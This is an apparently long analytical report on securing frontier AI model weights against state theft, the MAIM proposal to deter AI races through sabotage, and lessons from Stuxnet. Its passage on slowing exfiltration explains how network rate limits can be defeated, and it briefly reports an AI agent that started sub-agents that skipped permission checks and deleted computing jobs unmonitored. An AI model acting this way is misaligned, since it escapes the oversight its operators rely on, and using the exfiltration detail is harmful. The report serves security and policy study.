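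Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. For example, excellent passwords don't help if a supplier's software contains a hidden way in. RAND assumed that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A developer has a much harder task if its own government's intelligence services want the weights, because they can operate on home soil and use the power of the state.

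### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to one class of attacker. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably stop the third class and the two below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
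| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

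The same country can be an SL4 or an SL5 threat, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND's fourth class covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and its fifth covers the few that such a state gives top priority. A state might give top priority to stealing a model that can break into a power grid or weaken encryption, but might never do so for one that helps a company write marketing copy.

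The number of layers matters because an intruder has to get through all of them. If an intruder has a one in three chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 11%, four about 1.2%, and eight about 0.015%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all eight, they amount to a single layer. A state can also try repeatedly, and forty attempts at 1.2% each would give it about a 39% chance of at least one success.

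RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

Developers have not always met even the lower security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. A company that did this would fail SL2, however secure its data centres were.

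### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

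Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, because an outsider may miss both controls that a company keeps secret and weaknesses that only an insider could see. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

But Anthropic's own documents support the main finding. In its August risk report, the company says its safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel exploits, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. Anthropic disputes how RAND reached its rating but does not claim to be at SL4, the lowest level meant to stop state hackers.

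The documents also make "just below SL3" plausible. Anthropic calls its stronger set of protections ASL-3, a label from its own safety policy that is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. Its February 2026 risk report excluded from ASL-3's scope any insider who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights, and SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds, so the exclusion may also cover some people outside the company.

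The February report lists ten controls. A second employee must approve access to the weights, for example, and staff devices can run only approved software. Administrators have to log in again every hour, and a stolen password should not work from outside approved networks. The August report also lists ten, but Anthropic removed caveats on six of them from the public version. It has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but without the caveats, outsiders cannot judge how well most of the controls work.

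### Slowing the file down

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which can turn a quick theft of such a large file into a slow one. One trillion weights at one byte each make 8 trillion bits. On a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At 1 megabit a second, the copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The owner would have that long to notice, and might release a better model before the copy was complete. With the faster connection, an intruder could start on a Saturday morning and finish before anyone returned to work.

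RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical for a model that serves customers, because its answers have to be sent out too. Suppose 100,000 people use a model at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. The answers total 160 megabits a second, so limiting the whole service to 1 megabit a second would make it unusable. If an intruder could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that capacity, they could copy the file out in about 14 hours. A developer can set much tighter limits on the servers where it stores the weights than on those that answer customers, but the second group needs a copy of the weights too.

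An intruder can also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte, which halves the transfer time but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat. Ten separate connections at 1 megabit per second each would cut the transfer from 93 days to just over nine, unless the limit applied to their total. A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, copying the weights from a less protected site or persuading an administrator to raise the limit. It also doesn't affect an intruder who runs the model on the owner's computers and takes only the answers.

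A slow transfer helps defenders only if they notice it. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who set an AI agent to work on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Monitoring did not cover these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the deletion was an accident and has since added controls. A thief copying weights at 1 megabit a second would not cause such an obvious disruption.

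### The known incidents

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. *The New York Times*, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, a belief outsiders have no way to check.

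The most serious proven theft also involved know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another.

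To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. They did not have to prove that the government had recruited him or given him orders, so the verdict does not establish a state operation. The case does show the limits of a defence that relies on the weights being too large to move quickly, because documents are much smaller. At 3,000 bytes of text a page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, which would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in 48 seconds. RAND noted in later work on know-how that a company can gather its weights in one place far more easily than its methods.

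Hackers have also used AI companies' names to reach people outside those companies. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Proofpoint linked to China through the hackers' malware, servers and choice of targets. In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. From July they impersonated a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist. Later messages carried malicious files or tried to trick recipients into giving up their passwords.

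The group approached fewer than ten people, all of them connected with AI policy. Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. The campaign is evidence of ordinary political espionage about AI. Readers can learn little from it about the security of Anthropic's servers, because the hackers did not need to access them.

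Two other cases in 2026 involved intrusions by people with no apparent link to a state. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of an outside tip and says nobody took weights or customer data. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with a Claude model's help. A theft of weights would often begin with an intruder getting into part of a company's network, though copying the weights would take much more than that.

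Weights have leaked before, though not through espionage. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. RAND counts these as one known case, and arguably two, of a developer permanently losing control of a leading model's weights. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its data centre.

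None of these incidents gave a state the weights of a closed frontier model. In September 2026, American agencies jointly accused six Chinese companies of distillation, not of stealing files. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What SL5 would cost

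There is no reliable cost estimate for SL5 because some of the equipment it requires does not exist. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Developers would need specialised hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights. They would also have to redesign data centres, verify key components and buy only from suppliers they trusted completely. RAND expected some of this to take years.

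Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much effort smaller improvements take. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a push that began in April, when the company decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. It removed standing access to the weights and customer data from some people and automated accounts, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had finished by early summer.

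If each of those engineers costs $1 million a year and the work took three months, the bill for their time was

150 × $1 million × ¼ = $37.5 million.

This sum is less than a fifth of what RAND's sources gave as the training cost of Gemini Ultra, an older and much smaller project than today's. But it excludes equipment, the researchers' time and the cost of delaying Anthropic's products. In August, after all this work, Anthropic still did not claim that it could stop state attackers, and reaching SL5 would cost far more.

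Slower research could matter more to developers than the money. Under SL5, anyone entering the rooms where the weights are stored is supervised, and the isolated network stays isolated even when connecting a device would help fix an urgent fault. If a researcher runs one experiment a day, each depending on the result of the last, and the new procedures add half a day to each, the researcher would complete ten experiments instead of fifteen in three working weeks. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen also expects isolated systems, stricter control of suppliers and narrower staff access to slow the companies down.

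How much strict security slows developers down depends partly on its design. RAND points out that most work with a model does not require reading all its weights. A researcher who wants to test a model's answers can use software that returns only those answers. Early research on small models may not need the strictest protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn Security Level 5 into detailed requirements for data centres, includes productivity among its aims. The burden would fall most heavily on people who alter large models directly, whose work often determines how fast a developer advances.

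### Should the law require it?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". She is also one of the experts RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 study.

The economic argument for a legal duty to protect model weights is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign service steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that accepts slower research to protect its weights may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

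If China can steal a copy of an American model soon after its training ends, the speed a developer gains by neglecting security benefits China as well. This weakens developers' objection that security measures would slow them down but not their foreign rivals. The objection is stronger against measures that take a lot of time and add little protection, but RAND's experts could not agree on which of the SL4 and SL5 measures those were.

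Nobody can meet SL5 yet, so a law that required it now would force developers to stop training frontier models or falsely claim to comply. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Anthropic dropped the fixed lists of controls in its earlier policy because it found them too rigid. A legislature would find it harder than a company to correct an outdated list.

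Open-weight models limit what such a law could achieve. On the British and American tests, the best Chinese open-weight models of mid-2026 were about four to seven months behind the frontier. If that lag holds, guarding a model's weights keeps its abilities from a rival only for months. That may be long enough for defenders to fix the flaws that a model like Mythos can find. The delay would matter even more if AI began to speed up its own development, because a stolen model could then help the thief build the next one. For an ordinary model, a delay of a few months would hardly justify the cost of SL5.

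A more workable law would tie the level of protection to what a model can do and introduce the requirements in stages. It could require SL3 for frontier models now and set later dates for SL4 and the parts of SL5 that take longest to build. Inspectors would need the internal access that Anthropic says RAND lacked. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Rosen wants the federal government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. Without that support, companies required to stop foreign intelligence services would have to defend against methods that only governments know about.

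## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that AI projects should stay open to attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think a state will not bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to disable the attempt, and they call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Security strong enough to stop foreign thieves from stealing a laboratory's model weights would also stop most foreign hackers from damaging its work, so it would weaken the deterrent.

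### Why a rival's superintelligence would be a threat

The argument is about superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose country B is close to building it and country A is not. If B keeps control of the system, it might quickly develop missile defences or cyberweapons that cancel out A's nuclear deterrent, leaving A dependent on B's goodwill. If B loses control, the system could endanger A along with everyone else. A's survival is at risk either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

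They think the likeliest route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. A developer with a short lead could then pull far ahead. At that speed, an eight-month lead like the one CAISI measured over DeepSeek V4 Pro would be worth 80 months of ordinary progress.

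The argument also depends on what the weaker state expects to happen. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists as its first premise that China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. That would mean the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power.

The outcome might not be so extreme. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China had stayed only about six months behind, that it could steal the winning model, and that nuclear powers could probably harden their weapons against an AI-enabled first strike. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against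 superintelligence. Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly. He adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that scientific discoveries need checking and new weapons need manufacturing, so a lead in AI may take years to become an advantage in power.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, answered Hendrycks's critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that the leading companies are planning for a recursion, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. This is a good reason for a state to watch its rivals closely and prepare, but a weaker reason to risk a war, because a state would first want to be fairly sure of the danger.

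### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and Khoja believe states could already sabotage a frontier project. Such a project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its research.

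Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that rises from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The top rung is broader hostilities, which threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other government a chance to back down before a physical strike and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

Covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. It works best when the developer blames its own engineers for a bad result, but then the developer's government never learns that the project went further than a rival would tolerate. An attacker who wants the government to know has to reveal the sabotage, which helps the developer find and repair the damage.

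### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default regime because they expect states to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone endorses the idea. They also recommend that states make this situation more orderly and keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, since MAIM depends on that vulnerability.

The recommended measures are meant to prevent mistakes and unnecessary damage. Rival governments would discuss which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. They would avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Later they would also check where chips are located and inspect data centres,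 using AI for some of the inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not clearly separate its prediction from its recommendation. A defender of MAIM concedes, in an unsigned comment under their article, that the paper could have been clearer. The distinction matters because either part could be right without the other. If states are going to sabotage one another anyway, a government might still prefer hardening its laboratories to leaving them exposed. If they are not, adopting MAIM would introduce a new danger.

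There is little public evidence for the prediction so far. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, asks why states have not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Defenders of MAIM could answer that no project had yet come close enough to superintelligence, or that any sabotage was secret. Either answer could be true, but both make the prediction hard to test.

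### What would it take to deter a state?

A simple calculation shows which conditions matter most. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Hendrycks and colleagues. Let G be what a state gains if its project succeeds, C what it loses if a rival stops the project, and p the probability that a rival does stop it. If staying out of the race costs nothing, racing pays when

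(1 − p)G > pC.

To stop the project, a rival must detect it, dare to act and carry out an attack that works. If the chances of these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, then

p = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Racing is then worthwhile if 0.85G is greater than 0.15C. To deter the state, the loss would have to be more than 5.7 times the gain. The table shows what happens when only the chance of detection changes.

| Chance of detection | Chance that a rival stops the project | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
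|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 12.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

Better intelligence helps a great deal at first, but even with perfect detection, the racing state has a 75% chance of success because the rival may decide not to attack or the attack may fail. If the chances of detection, of the rival deciding to attack, and of the attack working all rise to 80%, the rival stops the project about half the time. A loss about equal to the gain from success is then enough to deter the racing state.

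The threatened loss may also be too small to deter a state. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop racing. The loss would be large compared with the gain from world dominance only if the attacks spread beyond AI.

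The calculation also assumes that governments are indifferent to risk. MIRI notes that a cautious government might stay out of the race even when racing is the better choice on average, because it fears losing a huge investment or starting a war. But fear of a rival's victory could make a normally cautious government gamble.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A state cannot carry out its threat unless it knows when a project has become dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that both the United States and China are likely to misjudge this. Chips, computing and data centres are the easiest to watch, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, partly because the company needed much less infrastructure than American developers.

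The number of places to watch makes this harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and prepare an attack when China was only building a national cloud service, or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. China would also have good reason to spread false reports that it was behind, to avoid sabotage.

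Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem. But a state would still lack the reliable warning it needs, and the threat of sabotage gives its rival one more reason to hide its work.

The proposal's proponents hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI thinks this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as a data centre with no clear link to a dangerous project, but MIRI calls this blackmail that other states would have reason to resist.

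### Where to draw the line

Even a state that could see everything inside a rival's laboratory would have to decide what to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line, such as a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation by themselves. MIRI replies that laboratories automate their research gradually. If AI does 60% of the work one year and 70% the next, there may never be a moment that clearly justifies an attack. Abilities also improve together, so a model trained to program better will probably be better at AI research too. Developers themselves cannot predict these abilities well, and they can add to them after training.

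According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Continuing talks between governments could make an AI red line clearer over time, and a mild act of sabotage could show that a state had crossed it.

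The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because a vague red line is much harder to defend when the two sides also cannot agree on the facts. If a cyberattack blacks out American cities, both governments will know that something very serious has happened, even if they disagree about the response. But if a Chinese laboratory lets its AI systems run experiments without human approval, American officials may not know, and Chinese officials may consider it ordinary engineering.

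### Delay, dispersal and hiding

Sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers monitor training closely, so MIRI expects them to notice many attacks and restore the last good copy of the model. A cyberattack that destroys chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and staff could turn off the power before it reached every chip. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI's researcher had seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but didn't stop it. MIRI admits that these exercises are a limited sample.

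Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat forces that state to spend money and effort on protection, and may persuade it to choose less dangerous methods. If it continues anyway, its rivals learn that it is set on dominance. In their view, MAIM only has to work for some years, until states agree on something more stable.

Whether delay is enough depends on how far ahead the leader is. If China were eight months behind and could delay American projects by eight months, it would catch up. But if the two sides sabotaged each other, as they did in the exercises, the gap might stay about the same.

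A developer could also make its project harder to find or destroy. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that it could train a model across many sites, move the work after an attack or build underground. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hiding data centres is slow and expensive because they are large, hot and costly. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre before it is finished. A building site is easier to observe than an algorithm, but the attacker would be destroying a data centre that had not yet trained any model.

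Better computer security would also create a problem for MAIM, because it would make the milder forms of sabotage less practical while leaving the most dangerous one available. If developers reach the level of security needed to stop foreign intelligence services, hackers will find it very hard to degrade a training run, but a missile could still destroy the data centre. Following MAIM's advice against hardening could prevent this, but it would leave the model weights easier to steal. The anonymous defender considers such theft a form of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals, but this will probably not reassure a government that has just spent billions of dollars on its lead.

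### Retaliation and the incentive to race

An attack on a data centre could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore risk American dominance rather than sabotage an American project. If American leaders expected this, China's threat would not deter them.

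Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Few people see AI development this way yet, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change as officials understand the stakes. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which also aims to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

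In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. They also suggest that policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but this is less convincing now that the American government's testing centre has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

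Fear of sabotage could also speed up the race it is meant to prevent. A state that builds superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to block the attack, so each side has a reason to hurry. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack first and so considers attacking earlier. In their 2025 commentary, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

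The earlier calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that G is 100, C is 600 and p is still 0.15. Racing is worth 85 − 90 = −5, so the state stays out. Now suppose that staying out carries a 10% chance that the rival will win, which would mean a loss of 100, and that joining the race would remove this risk. Staying out is then worth −10, so racing looks better even though the threat of sabotage has not changed. The threat can deter both sides only if each believes that the other will stay out too.

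Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race will happen anyway unless something restrains it. They prefer a race in which each state can see and damage the other's projects to one in which both hide and fortify them. That is reasonable, but it assumes that governments would accept leaving their projects exposed. A government that responded to MAIM by hiding and fortifying its projects would bring about the kind of race they fear.

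### How nuclear deterrence differs

The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, states would threaten to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, possibly before it has harmed anyone, rather than to punish it after an attack.

MIRI describes this as the difference between deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation severe enough that an action isn't worth taking even if it succeeds, and deterrence by denial, which makes the action likely to fail. Specialists often consider denial more stable, but it works only if failure is very likely, and MIRI doubts that sabotage can make failure that likely. If it can't, states would have to add threats against targets unrelated to AI, which would turn MAIM into a more dangerous system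 of punishment.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear half of the comparison in mathematical terms. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

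If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile when the prize is worth more than about 12. At a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π, the chance of success, close to zero for a nuclear first strike, so almost no prize would justify one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to build controllable superintelligence will dominate its rivals so completely that they cannot retaliate. A threat of sabotage therefore has to take effect before the project succeeds, whereas a nuclear force can deter for decades without being used.

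Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. It depends on both sides being able to strike first successfully, whereas nuclear peace depended on both knowing that a first strike would fail. Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to attribute to a country. None of this is reliably true of AI progress or of attempts to sabotage it.

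Hendrycks and Khoja say critics take the comparison too literally. MAIM does not need retaliation, because a state acts when it feels threatened and does not wait to be attacked. It does not need attribution either, since the risk of sabotage may deter a developer that would never learn who was responsible. This second point holds only for denial. A state that uses sabotage as a warning, as the escalation ladder requires, has to let its rival know who did it and why.

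### Responses in 2026

RAND researchers have continued to look for alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient, so that the country could get through the transition to human-level AI without racing or holding back its own progress. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would back the promise with better intelligence, continued investment and AI infrastructure that is dispersed, hidden and well defended. His approach is almost the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack. It would also be hard to verify, because a well-hidden data centre is as difficult for an inspector to find as for a saboteur.

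Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety and cooperation ahead of racing. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), uses game theory to explore when cooperation could be in both countries' interest. Root finds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation.

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, wants the United States to start rehearsing its responses to Chinese AI progress, up to strikes on data centres. He made the proposal in a September paper, which Wilkins (2026) reports on in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Rehearsals would make an American threat more credible. But MAIM is mutual, so the United States would also have to tolerate Chinese plans to attack American data centres,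 and there is no sign that its leaders would.

Neither government has publicly adopted MAIM as policy. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the attitude MAIM is supposed to discourage. Mazarr sees little sign that either country expects a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. If he is right, the fear that is supposed to drive MAIM is not yet strong enough on either side.

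### How much time would there be?

Automated AI research could produce that fear quickly and would leave less time to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. MIRI thinks it could happen too fast for a rival to identify and respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

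Suppose an intelligence agency needs a month to confirm that a recursion has begun, its government needs two weeks to decide whether to attack, and the attack takes another two weeks. If the recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, the government has four months to spare. But if the laboratory is working at ten times the usual speed, it will have made 20 months of ordinary progress by the time the attack is complete. If the recursion takes only six weeks, the government has to order the attack before the agency has confirmed that the recursion has begun.

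It may not be clear when those weeks begin. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of such a process may already be under way, because AI engineering now depends so heavily on AI programming agents. A rival would have to judge from outside when human researchers had stopped directing the work.

A government that expected to have only weeks to act would want to prepare in advance. It might hide software in the rival's laboratories, which would create the cybersecurity dilemma that Buchanan described. Or it might give its commanders permission to attack when certain warning signs appeared, which would leave less room to correct a false alarm.

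MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. States would find these easier to monitor than research inside a laboratory, and would have more time to respond. MIRI wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether, which goes well beyond what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. The earlier red line would also mean threatening factories and data centres long before anyone knew whether they would be used to build superintelligence.

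## What past sabotage shows about attacking an AI system

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. China's complaints about attacks on DeepSeek concern the company's online service, not its training. The nearest evidence of how well such sabotage could work, and so how much time it could gain the attacker, comes from cyberattacks on nuclear programmes, experiments with altered training data and, since March 2026, drone strikes on commercial data centres.

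A frontier training run is an unusual target because it breaks down often and its staff plan for that. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Staff regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and return to the last good one after a failure, so a saboteur who crashed such a run once would add little to their work. They also watch the loss, a running measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and test the model repeatedly.

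### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, found that it changed the speed of their motors. He explains in The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* that this causes vibrations severe enough to break the centrifuges. The security firm Symantec found that the worm's code raised the speed from a little over 1,000 cycles per second to 1,410, and at other times cut it to 2. Meanwhile, the worm sent the operators normal readings. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that a Dutch agent installed Stuxnet in the autumn of 2007 and that nobody discovered it for three years.

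The usual estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant to Stuxnet. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred this from the number that Iran removed and replaced in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so some of the losses may have had other causes.

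Estimates of the delay differ much more. ISIS, as quoted by Iran Times, concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed "the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the setback at 18 months to two years. A year later, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive and that the attack might even have helped Iran.

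Analysts disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose 9,000 identical centrifuges need 12 months to enrich a certain amount of uranium. With 8,000, the same work takes 13.5 months, a delay of six weeks, or less if Iran replaces the broken ones. But ISIS thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. That would leave enough for 3,000 to 6,000 beyond the 9,000 in place, and replacing 1,000 would use up between a sixth and a third of those. An analyst who cares about the plant's eventual size would call that a serious loss.

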